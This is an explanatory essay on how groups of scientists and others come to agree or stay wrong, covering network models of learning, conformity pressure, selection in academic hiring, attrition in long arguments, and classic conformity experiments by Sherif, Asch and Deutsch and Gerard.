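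| How people treat results from those who disagree | 16 trials per person per round | 64 trials per person per round |
|---|---|---|
| Trust them fully | 5,121 | 1,287 |
| Discount them mildly | 7,867 | 1,955 |
| Discount them in proportion to the disagreement (m = 1) | 14,649 | 3,233 |
| Discount them heavily | 19,215 | 7,499 |

These simulations show that distrust can harm a group even when it seems reasonable to each person. They don't show that people should trust everyone, because everyone in them reports their results honestly, and discounting can help a group when some sources are biased.

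O'Connor and Weatherall's example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks, in the mid-1970s. Antibiotics can treat it, but in the early 1990s Steere began to worry that doctors were diagnosing it too often and prescribing harmful courses of them. Thousands of patients and some doctors believe that the infection can persist and needs long-term antibiotics. They cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most physicians attribute patients' lasting symptoms to earlier damage or other illnesses, and cite randomised trials in which long-term antibiotics brought no benefit.

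Believers in chronic Lyme disease and establishment doctors both seem to want to help patients, and both can read the same studies. But the believers suspect the medical establishment of serving insurance companies, while the establishment doctors regard their opponents as quacks. The model shows that a split like this could arise without dishonesty or wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that distrust caused this one. Doctors may also disagree about how much weight to give to randomised trials, animal studies and their own patients' experiences, and the model leaves out such differences.

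Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. In a later model that O'Connor and Weatherall describe, people who agreed about one question trusted each other's evidence more on unrelated questions. Groups split into factions that disagreed about several questions at once. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest this may help explain why Americans divided along political lines over whether hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, worked against COVID-19.

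### Preferring to do what others do

A group can also neglect the better option after some of its members have learned that it is better. In a model from Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, people want to choose the option that works best, but they also want to do what their neighbours do. They start out uncertain how well either option works. To compare the options, they add an amount k to an option's estimated success rate for each neighbour who chose it in the last round, and subtract k for each neighbour who chose the other. It follows that a person uses B only if:

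estimated advantage of B > 2k × (number of neighbours using A − number using B)

Suppose B works 55% of the time and A 50%, and k is 0.01. In a complete network of ten where the other nine people all use A, a person would need to think B better by 18 percentage points before trying it, so someone who knew its true advantage of 5 points would never try it. In a ring, a person whose two neighbours use A would need to think B better by only 4 points, so someone who learned its true advantage would switch.

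The same rule can keep a clique on the worse option. Suppose that in the earlier example of two groups of five with one link between them, one group uses A and the other uses B. The member of the A group who has the outside link sees results from B and eventually learns that it is better. But four of this person's neighbours use A and only one uses B, so switching would require an advantage of 6 points, and the linked member keeps using A. Because people share only the results of their own trials, the other four members of the A group never hear how well B works.

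Here the linked member knows the truth but still fails to pass it on, whereas under the majority rule in the earlier version of this example, that member was mistaken too. Even a whole subgroup that knows B is better keeps using A if its members have strong ties to one another and weak ties to outsiders who use B.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated random networks of ten people choosing between two options with success rates of 50% and 55%. With no pressure to conform or very slight pressure (k = 0.0005), 96% of groups settled on the better option, but only 55% did under strong pressure (k = 0.1). At that strength, having one more neighbour on A than on B outweighs any advantage of up to 20 percentage points, so the group's choice is close to random.

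Conformity does more damage when there are more options. When k was 0.5 and one option was better than the rest, groups found that option 34% of the time among three options, 25% among four and 19% among five, which is about as often as they would by guessing. Without conformity, groups with five options found the better one more than 88% of the time.

Unanimous behaviour under such pressure is also weak evidence of what people believe. With k at 1, everyone acted the same way in 99% of groups, but they also shared the same belief in only about 16%.

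Conformity can sometimes help. If one person switches to B because of good evidence, a neighbour who copies the switch may start using B before seeing enough results to be convinced. In ring networks, this could shorten the time groups took to adopt B by a quarter or more, with little effect on how often they adopted it. But across most networks and settings, more conformity led groups to make worse choices.

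Conformity matters less when the difference between the options is large. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that even strong social pressure won't protect the belief that cyanide is safe to drink. In the simulations, groups also became more likely to learn the truth when people more often ignored their neighbours and acted on their own beliefs, although doing this only occasionally made little difference.

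### Two medical cases

In the early 1700s, the English aristocrat Lady Mary Wortley Montagu learned in Turkey about variolation, which protected people from smallpox by putting infected pus into a small scratch. Patients usually had a mild illness and were then immune. Her physician, Charles Maitland, oversaw the procedure on her son there. After they returned to England, physicians resisted the practice, and even Maitland hesitated to perform it in front of his colleagues.

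In 1722 Caroline, the Princess of Wales, agreed at Lady Mary's urging to let two of her children undergo the procedure. The practice then spread quickly among the nobility. Maitland resembles the linked member of the A group, because he knew that the procedure worked but was reluctant to use it among colleagues who did not. The princess could change other people's behaviour because she had great influence and faced little pressure herself. Nobody in the model has this combination, since links carry influence equally in both directions.

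In 1846 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis took a post at a maternity clinic in Vienna where student doctors delivered babies. About 10% of the patients died of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in a neighbouring clinic run by midwives. Semmelweis suspected that the students were carrying particles from corpses to their patients. In 1847 he made the students wash their hands. Deaths fell sharply, but other doctors rejected the practice.

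Weatherall and O'Connor think conformity probably played a part, but they give two other possible explanations. Doctors may have found Semmelweis's theory so implausible that his results could not convince them, or they may have thought he was a quack and distrusted his data. The case that conformity played a part is stronger for Maitland, who already believed in variolation and was willing to perform it in Turkey.

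How to correct such an error depends on its cause. If conformity within a clique sustains the error, more links to outsiders who use the better option should help. If distrust sustains it, new links will help only if people have some reason to trust the outsiders. For the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers to review the evidence, in the hope that both sides would trust them.

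### How the shape of the network matters

In these models, the effect of a network's shape depends on whether people only share evidence or also try to conform. *Ignorance in Social Networks* compared groups of 64 people who trusted one another fully and felt no pressure to conform, in networks with about 3% of the possible links. Groups that reached the truth took an average of 68,818 rounds in a star, 109,127 in a ring, and about 120,000 in each of two kinds of irregular network. In one kind, newcomers tended to link to people who already had many links, and the other was made by randomly rewiring a ring.

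A central person is much less helpful when people want to conform. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations with strong conformity, rings of ten people settled on the better option 87% of the time, while wheels did so only 57% of the time. The person in the middle of a wheel influences the others most but also faces the most pressure from them. When groups consisted of two complete networks joined by one link, strong conformity left 25–50% of them permanently split.

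*Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives* (Hahn, 2023) describes simulations in which people told each other only whether they thought a claim was true. Here too, the accuracy of their beliefs depended on the shape of the network, even among networks with the same numbers of people and links. The number of contacts a believer has therefore cannot alone predict how well the community will correct its mistakes.

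### When stubbornness helps

A group falls into the trap by giving up on B too soon, so members who are slow to give up can protect the group. When B cured 60% of patients, the lone doctor who started with a credence of 0.6 had a 44% chance of abandoning it. A doctor who started at 0.9 would have only a 9% chance, because failures would have to outnumber cures by six before that doctor abandoned B. In a group, such a doctor would keep producing results that could win back colleagues who had given up.

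In 2010, Zollman found that groups can benefit when their members start with strong opinions, because they then keep testing different options for longer. In a later survey, Zollman adds that confirmation bias can have a similar effect, citing a 2024 paper by Gabriel and O'Connor. People with confirmation bias tend to discount evidence against what they already believe, so a few early failures are less likely to make them drop an option.

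Keeping options alive helps only when the problem is hard, and it delays agreement. Some ways of doing it also make permanent splits more likely. In the basic model, stubbornness helps only if some people are stubborn about B. Those who insist on A produce no new information, because everyone already knows how well A works. Even B's supporters must be willing to give up eventually, or they would keep using B even when it really was worse.

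People may also be unwilling to test the alternative. A doctor who tries a treatment that seems inferior bears the consequences of any failures, while the whole community benefits from the results. Individuals acting in their own interest may therefore explore less than the group needs.

Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that variety helps. Zollman reviews several in which people in networks searched for the best of many possible solutions. Groups sometimes performed better when members could see less of one another's work, because they tried more varied solutions. These experiments did not reproduce the trap in which everyone abandons one of two options.

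### Holding several theories at once

A community might also avoid abandoning an alternative if its members considered several theories at the same time. In network models of science, a pluralist agent holds rival theories and records how strongly it favours each, while a monist agent has only one model, which it adjusts to fit new evidence. Initial results reported in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) suggest that these models need pluralist agents.

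Their simulations use two eighteenth-century theories of combustion. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning material releases a substance called phlogiston, so it should lose mass. According to the oxygen theory, the material takes in oxygen, so it should gain mass. In one simulation, 24 pluralist agents saw evidence of mass loss for 80 rounds and then evidence of mass gain. Four agents saw the new evidence clearly, and the other 20 saw only a very weak version.

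When agents told one another how strongly they favoured each theory, the twenty with weak evidence came to favour oxygen almost completely. When agents shared only their estimates of the quantities within each theory, the twenty did not get that far in the remaining 520 rounds, and they moved towards oxygen even more slowly than agents who shared nothing. So agents with weak evidence needed to hear which theory others favoured, as well as what each theory predicted. Sharing these preferences worked because the four agents who led the change had good evidence.

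In another simulation, agents compared the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning. Eight observed only how much gas a burning material took up, and eight observed only its change in mass. Both theories initially predicted the same gas uptake. When the agents shared their estimates but not which theory they preferred, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared their preferences, both groups favoured oxygen.

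The case against monist agents is partly built into the simulations, since an agent with only one model cannot switch to another. The simulations also leave out the possibility that a community stops testing the alternative, because agents do not choose their experiments and evidence keeps arriving whichever theory they favour. The doctors in Bala and Goyal's model already keep some credence in B after they stop using it, but that credence gives them no reason to test it again. As a next step, Hallgren and colleagues propose letting agents choose their own experiments, which could show whether pluralists keep testing a theory they no longer favour.

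## How groups come to consist of people who agree

In most of the models so far, the same people stayed in the group, and its opinion changed only when theirs did. Real groups admit newcomers, turn others away and lose members. A university department that is evenly split over a theory can become nearly unanimous within a generation, without anyone changing their mind, if it hires mostly from one side. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who enters or stays in a group.

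### Beetles and professors

In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle together in jars, with plenty of food and space. They expected the fitter species to win every time. One species always died out, but it was sometimes the fitter one. Flour beetles eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so a species that gets ahead tends to get further ahead.

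Akerlof and Michaillat noticed the same pattern in their model of academic careers, with scientists who hold rival theories in place of the beetles and job candidates in place of the eggs. One of two theories describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Established scientists keep the same theory for life and train students who hold it too. A randomly chosen established scientist judges each student's research and decides whether to give the student a permanent post. Students who are turned down leave the profession. Those with the better theory tend to produce better research, but luck and skill also affect its quality, so judges make mistakes.

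Three numbers describe the judges. Significance (α) is the probability that an unbiased judge rejects a candidate who holds the better theory. Power (1 − β) is the probability that an unbiased judge rejects a candidate who holds the worse theory, so β is the probability that the judge appoints such a candidate. The difference between power and significance measures how well the field tells the two theories apart. Bias (ε) is how far judges favour their own side. A judge who holds the worse theory rejects supporters of the better one with probability (1 + ε)α and appoints supporters of the worse one with probability (1 + ε)β. For a judge who holds the better theory, these probabilities are (1 − ε)α and (1 − ε)β.

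Suppose α is 0.4, power is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. Unbiased judges would appoint 60% of candidates with the better theory and 50% of those with the worse one. Biased judges appoint these shares:

| | Judge holds the better theory | Judge holds the worse theory |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate holds the better theory | 68% | 52% |
| Candidate holds the worse theory | 40% | 60% |

If almost all the judges hold the worse theory, its supporters are more likely to get posts, even though their research is worse on average.

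### When the better theory dies out

Let σ be the share of established scientists who hold the better theory. A candidate faces a judge from that side with probability σ, and one from the other side with probability 1 − σ. Averaging over the judges gives:

chance of a post with the better theory = 1 − α[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

chance of a post with the worse theory = β[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

Each established scientist trains λ candidates a year, and both sides retire at the same rate. Retirement therefore doesn't affect their relative sizes, and the share changes like this:

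yearly change in σ = λ × σ(1 − σ) × (chance with the better theory − chance with the worse theory)

Without bias, the difference in the final bracket is power minus significance. So the better theory always wins if judges can tell the theories apart at all, but it may take a long time. If each scientist trains one candidate every five years, the better theory takes about 220 years to grow from 10% of the field to 90% when power is 0.5, and 44 years when power is 0.9. This is Friedman's view that weak evidence only slows the weeding out of false theories.

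With bias, the difference can be negative. It is zero when the better theory's share equals:

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) ÷ (ε(α + β))]

In the example, this threshold is 22% of established scientists. If fewer than that start with the better theory, it dies out. If 10% held it at the start, its share would fall to 1% in about 190 years. This happens even though its supporters are no more biased than their rivals and do better research on average, because they are too rarely the judges.

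Raising power to 0.6 removes the trap. Judges who hold the worse theory would then appoint 48% of their own side's candidates but still 52% of the other side's, so the better theory's share would grow from any starting point. In this example, the trap disappears once power exceeds 0.57.

In a plain-language summary in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Michaillat warns that "even the slightest bias" may halt progress. This is true only if judges can barely tell the theories apart. For example, with a significance of 0.4 and a power of 0.5, a bias below 0.11 would be harmless.

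The better theory can lose even when judges are unbiased. In an earlier version of the model, presented in *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), one side can train more candidates than the other. With the numbers above and no bias, the worse theory wins if each of its supporters trains more than 1.2 times as many candidates as each supporter of the better theory.

### Four historical cases

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four cases. In two of them, evidence that could settle the question did not exist for a long time.

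Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543, but few people accepted it for almost a century. In 1551, the astronomer Erasmus Reinhold based important tables on its methods, but did not believe the Earth moved. Kepler's work on elliptical orbits brought the theory some support. It spread rapidly only after 1609, when Galileo's telescopes showed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were hard to reconcile with the old model.

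In 1887 the Boston lawyer Uriel Crocker argued that an economy's productive capacity could exceed what people were willing and able to buy. A Harvard professor, Silas Macvane, called the idea absurd. Crocker complained in a later book that no professional economist had ever publicly accepted it. Economists took such theories seriously only after the Great Depression and Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936.

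In the other two cases, evidence existed but had little effect on who became a doctor. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis compared matched groups of pneumonia patients. Those bled in the first four days had a 76% higher death rate than those bled later. The Edinburgh physician John Hughes Bennett later treated 105 patients without bleeding, and none died, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. Yet in 1942 an influential textbook still recommended local bleeding for some patients. Doctors advanced by showing skill in existing treatments, and many thought it wrong to base a patient's treatment on what the historian John Harley Warner calls "somebody else's numbers."

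Radical mastectomy was a highly debilitating operation for breast cancer. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic showing that patients survived just as well after much smaller operations. In 1968 American surgeons still used radical mastectomy in 86% of breast cancer operations. Trainees became established surgeons by learning to perform the radical operation. Despite fierce opposition from surgeons, a randomised trial began more than ten years after Crile's publication and confirmed the findings in 1981.

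These cases show that weak or neglected evidence can delay a better theory for decades. They are weaker evidence that the delay could have been permanent. When scientists adopt a theory soon after strong evidence appears, as they did with heliocentrism, Friedman's view explains the timing as well as the model does. To tell the two explanations apart, historians would need to show that the better theory had been declining beforehand because its supporters failed to get posts. Akerlof and Michaillat do not show this for any of the four cases, and Crocker, a lawyer, presumably had no students to put forward for posts.

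Bloodletting fits the model least well. The model predicts that a practice in a trapped field will persist unless tests improve. But according to Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), doctors greatly reduced bloodletting during the nineteenth century because they accepted new theories about the causes of disease, not because of statistical tests.

### Evidence that scientists favour their own side

The model works only if judges favour candidates who share their beliefs, a form of homophily. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) examined how reviewers judged papers at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that designed its review system to keep out vague criteria and favouritism between close associates. The study used neuroscience as its example of a field with several rival schools. Reviewers with no close connection to a paper's authors still judged it more favourably than reviewers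 even further away in the network of co-authors. This suggests that reviewers favour their own school of thought, although favouritism through looser personal ties could produce the same pattern.

Evidence also seems to be weak in many fields. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period. Statisticians call this chance power too, but it describes single studies, not appointments, so it can't go directly into the model. Judges who rely on such studies still have little evidence to help them choose between theories.

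If established scientists keep rivals out of their fields, those fields should change when the scientists leave. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied fields in which eminent life scientists had died prematurely in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields afterward, while other people published more. In a 2015 version of the paper, which covered 452 deaths, the increase among non-collaborators averaged 8.6%. The newcomers' articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

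Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who is still alive. So leading scientists may keep rivals out even without rejecting them, because the rivals don't try to enter the field. But the study measured articles and citations, so it does not show that the dead scientists' theories were false or that the newcomers' were better.

### Scientists who change their minds

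The assumption that scientists never convert is only partly right. It comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. But Kuhn also observed that few chemists hesitated for more than a decade before preferring Lavoisier's oxygen theory to the phlogiston theory. A decade is too short for one generation to replace another, which means many chemists must have changed their minds.

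More recent evidence is mixed. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 machine-learning researchers who had published at leading conferences between 2003 and 2012. In late 2012 the neural network AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition, and the field moved towards deep learning. The study measured how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was only 41, so most researchers were not simply repeating their earlier work. However, those who had been more successful before the shift adapted more slowly.

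Researchers also had a reason not to adapt. After the shift, an extra ten points of similarity was associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower, but with slightly more papers. Bao and colleagues note that in geology, by contrast, senior scientists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones. Their data show what people worked on, which may differ from what they believed. Public tests also showed that deep learning worked, so we can learn little from this case about how people change their minds when evidence is weak.

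Even rare conversions can keep a field from settling on the worse theory. In an extension of the model, Akerlof and Michaillat let some students adopt the theory that their teacher rejects. When this happens often enough, a field with some ability to tell the theories apart always ends up with a majority for the better one. In the example with the 22% threshold, it is enough for about one student in a hundred to switch, even if students of both sides switch equally often. When nearly all teachers hold the worse theory, nearly all the students who switch move to the better one, which keeps it supplied with candidates. Supporters of the better theory also face only a small disadvantage in that example, since they are never more than 8 percentage points less likely to get a post.

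If judges could not tell the theories apart, with significance and power both at 0.5, about one student in ten would have to switch theories to keep either one from dominating. The field would then settle at an even split instead of on the true theory. A permanent trap is therefore most plausible where evidence is extremely weak and students rarely disagree with their teachers.

### Committees and rival institutions

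Akerlof and Michaillat report that their conclusion still holds when a committee of scientists makes the decision. Suppose three randomly chosen judges vote independently and the majority decides. The kind of candidate who is more likely to win one vote is also more likely to win two out of three, so the threshold in the example stays at 22%. The committee also magnifies the bias. If all three judges hold the worse theory, candidates with the better theory have a 53% chance of a post and their rivals have a 65% chance, compared with 52% and 60% before a single judge who holds the worse theory.

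Who chooses the judges matters much more. A minority that is unwelcome in the main institutions can set up its own, as deep learning researchers did in 2013 when they founded a conference that within a few years was one of the three most influential in machine learning. If each side in the example judged only its own candidates, 68% of those with the better theory would get posts, compared with 60% of the others, and the better theory would gain supporters however few it had at first.

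The same arrangement would help a worse theory survive in a field where most people hold the better one. The worse theory's supporters would have a 60% chance of a post instead of about 40%.

### Dropping out of a long argument

A group can also become unanimous without rejecting anyone, if people who disagree leave on their own. The economist Philip Trammell described how this happens with long arguments in a blog post, which *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length.

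Someone hears an unusual claim, listens to a first round of arguments for it, and stops there if they seem weak. If they seem strong, the person raises any remaining objections, a believer replies with a second round, and the process repeats. Trammell assumes that how strong an argument seems to someone is its real strength plus a random error. The errors average zero across everyone who hears the argument, but those who continue overrate it on average, because people who overrate an argument are more likely to want to hear the next one.

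Suppose that 1,000 people start on a case with five steps, and that 60% of those who hear each step accept it.

| Step | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

Only 78 of the 1,000 people, or 8%, accept all five steps, and they all believe the conclusion. The share accepting all five would be the same if an experiment made everyone hear every step and judge each one separately. But among the 130 people who heard all five steps, 60% believe the conclusion, and someone who asked only them could easily mistake this for evidence that people come to agree once they understand the arguments.

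Believers also have reason to think each sceptic is wrong. Someone who left at the third step objects to a step that all 78 believers examined and accepted. Of everyone who heard that step, 60% accepted it. The same is true of every other step, so believers can take each objection in turn and see that most people who considered it were unconvinced. But the conclusion depends on all five steps being sound, so the argument fails if even one objection is right.

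The sceptics will also look divided and badly informed. No more than 43% of them share any one objection, and the 400 who left at the first step have never heard the other four steps. Believers seem more impressive because they agree with one another and know the whole case.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, doubts that people hear arguments in order and stop at the first one they reject. Steiner thinks the result would be much the same if people sampled all the arguments at different rates and left when they were generally fed up.

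### How a bad argument can protect a belief

A movement may even benefit from making a poor argument early. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, quoted by Noosphere89, compares this to an advance-fee scam, in which an implausible story drives away everyone except those likely to pay. Similarly, an implausible early claim drives away critics who would otherwise have attacked later claims. A rude leader can have the same effect, because fewer people will bother to read and refute what the leader writes.

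Suppose only 10% of people accept the first step in the example, and nothing else changes. Just 100 people hear the second step, and 40 of them reject it, compared with 240 before. People therefore raise far fewer public objections to the later steps, although those steps are no better supported. But only 13 people come to believe the conclusion.

In this calculation, critics and believers become rarer in the same proportion. The protection is greater if people who check arguments carefully are more likely than others to leave at the first step, because those who remain will be easier to convince. 1a3orn argues that belief systems can develop this way without anyone planning it, because those that do are more likely to survive. That is plausible, but the comparison with scams does not show how often this happens.

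### Why believers are hard to move

One commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* objects that if believers are just people who happened to misjudge several arguments, one more good argument against the claim should convince many of them. In the example, 40% of the 78 believers would leave after hearing it. Committed believers usually seem much harder to persuade, so the commenter suspects that systematic biases, not random errors, led them to the belief.

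But attrition can produce stubborn believers too if people differ in how easily they accept arguments of this kind. Suppose half of the 1,000 people accept each step 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, so that the average at the first step is still 60%. About 169 people accept all five steps, and 164 of them come from the more receptive half. A further objection as strong as the earlier ones would remove only about 21% of these believers, because nearly all the people who were hardest to persuade have already left, even though nobody has become more stubborn.

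The commenter's main point still holds, because we still need to explain why one half is so receptive. The filter only explains how such people come to make up almost the whole group.

### What agreement among the well-read shows

The same filtering happens when a claim is true. Experts on evolution, for example, mostly accept it, and few people who reject it study it for years. Dismissing every belief that is popular among those who know most about it would mean dismissing most of science.

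How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on how much more likely people are to accept it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose they accept each of the five steps 70% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Learning that someone who reached the fifth step accepted it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17, which is weak evidence for the claim. If "well-read" means someone who accepted every step and stayed in the group, all well-read people believe the claim whether or not it is true, so the ratio is exactly 1 and their agreement is not evidence for or against the claim.

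The quality of critics' objections may also provide evidence. Raemon, a commenter discussing arguments about the risks of AI, became more convinced after reading critics who did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 accepts that poor objections count somewhat in a claim's favour, but thinks this evidence is weak because people who leave early will misunderstand the later arguments whether or not the claim is true. An objection from someone who knows the whole case therefore deserves much more attention than the number of uninformed objections.

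Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few people contribute far more than everyone else, so the people who leave a group may be unable to follow a correct argument. To outsiders, a small group that has understood something difficult looks much like one that is wrong because the people who disagreed have left.

Better evidence would come from people who heard the whole case for some reason other than being persuaded by its beginning. Researchers could choose people at random, pay them to hear all the arguments and the best replies, and record their opinions before and after. In the example with acceptance rates of 70% and 60%, about 17 people in 100 would accept the whole case if the claim was true, and about 8 if it was false. If 17 accepted it, that would favour the claim by about 95 to 1, compared with 1.17 to 1 for the opinion of one person who had chosen to keep listening. Real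 researchers could not be so confident, because they wouldn't know the acceptance rates in advance.

Trammell predicts that most people in such a study would not be persuaded, but gives no data. Jurors are in a similar position, because they have to stay for the rest of the trial even if the prosecution's opening speech doesn't convince them. People who regularly examine unusual claims are also useful judges, because they know the arguments for many claims they reject. But all of these methods measure how convincing a case is, and a clever case for a false claim might convince most people who have to listen to all of it. If a claim makes predictions that people can check soon, the results are better evidence than anyone's opinion of the arguments.

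## Pressure to agree when the evidence is weak

People who come to doubt a group's belief sometimes stay and say nothing because their friends belong to the group or it pays their salary. In most of the earlier models, people agreed because they took each other's opinions as evidence. People also agree to avoid the consequences of disagreeing, as did the simulated researchers who wanted to do what their neighbours did.

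### When silence pays

Suppose someone gains from speaking against the group only if events later prove them right. Speaking is then worthwhile if:

credence that the group is wrong × chance that a test will settle the matter × gain from being proved right > social cost of disagreeing

An engineer is 80% confident that a bridge design is unsafe. The bridge will certainly carry traffic, which will show whether the engineer is right. Being proved right is worth 100 units, and annoying colleagues means a loss of 10. The expected gain from speaking is 80 units, more than the loss, so the engineer speaks. A member of a congregation is equally confident that a doctrine about the afterlife is false, and faces the same possible gain and loss, but sees only a 1% chance that anyone will ever settle the question. The expected gain is then only 0.8 units, so this person stays silent.

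More evidence against the doctrine would hardly help, because the left side would rise only to 1 even if the member became certain that the doctrine was false. People whose beliefs are easy to test can also keep quiet when their evidence is weak. For an engineer with a credence of 0.05 that the bridge is unsafe, the left side is 5, so the engineer says nothing, although colleagues would surely want to discuss a 5% chance of collapse.

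The inequality leaves out people who value honesty for its own sake or enjoy an argument. It also describes only what people say. Conformity experiments show that other people can also change what someone privately believes, but some of the most famous experiments measured only public answers.

### Influence that lasts when people are alone

In a completely dark room, a small stationary light seems to move. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) tested 19 people alone and asked each to judge 100 times how far the light moved. Each person settled on a typical distance, but these distances varied between people, from less than half an inch to almost ten inches.

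Sherif then had people judge aloud in pairs and threes. In one group of three, the members' typical estimates differed by up to 6.8 inches when they judged alone, and by no more than 0.2 inches in their third session together. Other people judged in groups first and then alone, and most of them stayed close to their group's estimates.

*An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* describes a later experiment in which Sherif paired each of seven people with a confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenter. The confederate's estimates centred on 2 inches in the first pair, 3 in the second, and so on up to 8. When the seven people later judged alone, their typical estimates rose in the same order, from 2.7 to 7.8 inches, and 82% of their estimates fell within the confederate's range, compared with 67% when the confederate was in the room. One of them had resented the confederate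 and thought this had pushed their own estimates away from his. Three of the seven said the other person had not influenced them at all.

These people had nobody to agree with in the second session, so they were not just being polite. But it is easy to change people's minds about a light that does not really move. Nobody had an opinion about it beforehand, and people who find a distance hard to judge have good reason to treat someone else's estimate as evidence.

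In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* (Jiang, Marcowski and colleagues, 2023), participants chose repeatedly between a certain outcome, such as losing ten pandas to a disease, and a gamble. They then guessed what other people had chosen, and received feedback that made the others seem unusually cautious or bold. Participants' own choices moved towards those of the others, and the shift was still there three days later.

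### How long a planted belief survives

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used the moving light to test whether an arbitrary belief could persist after the people who introduced it had left. In one version, three confederates sat with one genuine participant and said that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people who judged without confederates said about 4. After each round of judgments, one confederate left and a new participant arrived, until only genuine participants remained. Estimates stayed inflated for several more replacements but gradually fell towards 4 inches, because newcomers tended to judge a little lower than the people they had learned from.

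Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary belief, so traditions that last must have some value of their own. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), objected that the planted estimate was unrealistically high and allowed almost no variation. They repeated the experiment with wider ranges. The table shows the average estimate and the share of estimates inside the planted range after the last confederate had left.

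| Further replacements after the last confederate left | Planted range of 9–15 inches | Planted range of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 inches (91% in range) | 15.9 inches (63% in range) |
| 3 | 9.9 inches (72%) | 8.2 inches (5%) |
| 7 | 7.3 inches (27%) | 6.5 inches (2%) |

Groups that never had a confederate averaged about 5 inches. Each replacement therefore preserved about 88% of the moderate exaggeration and 77% of the extreme one. At the 88% rate, half of an exaggeration disappears after about five replacements, just over one full turnover of a four-person group. These rates are rough because MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups with each range.

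The exaggerations faded because every newcomer could look at the light, and what they saw led them to give lower estimates. An arbitrary practice may last much longer when newcomers have no reason to abandon it. MacNeil and Sherif describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) in which groups of three had to choose numbers that added up to a target, without talking. Groups that began with a complicated method had changed to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that began with an easy method kept it for all eleven generations, although other methods were just as easy.

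A belief with no practical consequences resembles the easy method, since newcomers have no experience that would lead them to a different one. Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion therefore seems too strong for such beliefs. Their participants also had much less to lose by disagreeing than people outside the laboratory often do.

### Agreeing with an obvious mistake

In the 1950s Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after they had heard several confederates give the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, and people who judged alone made very few mistakes, but the 123 who heard the confederates repeated their mistake 37% of the time.

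Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with about 200 students in Bern (*The power of social influence*, 2023), and 33% of answers were wrong. The share fell to 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Participants in both experiments also often answered independently, giving the right answer about two-thirds of the time even though everyone who had spoken before them was wrong.

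The students also answered five political questions after hearing the confederates' answers. When the confederates said trade unions should have more power, 72% of students agreed, but only 29% supported the idea when the confederates opposed it. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader did not ask the questions again in private, so the results show that students agreed publicly, but not whether any of them changed their mind.

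In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard tried to measure how much of the agreement in Asch's experiment depended on an audience. Their participants made 24 comparisons on which three other people seemed to agree on a wrong answer.

| Situation | Average number of wrong answers that followed the others |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
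| Behind partitions, answering with a button | 5.9 |
| Behind partitions, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Behind partitions, after noting their own answer on a pad and before erasing it | 3.9 |
| Behind partitions, after writing their own answer on paper | 1.4 |

Participants made only about one-sixth fewer mistakes when they were separated. Some of the remaining mistakes probably came from informational influence, because people trusted three matching answers more than what they saw themselves. But the comparison understates normative influence, since many participants did not realise that their answers were anonymous to the others.

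The prize of a pair of theatre tickets for every member of the winning groups gave people a reason to be accurate, yet they made twice as many mistakes as people who were offered no prize. Almost half of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members. A common goal can therefore increase conformity even when the goal is to be right.

People who first wrote their answer on paper rarely changed it to match the group, so they must have been able to see which line was correct. Even a note that nobody else would read prevented about a third of the mistakes. This suggests that much of the agreement in the other versions was shallow, and that a group can learn more from its members if they record their opinions before hearing anyone else's.

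### Caring about being right

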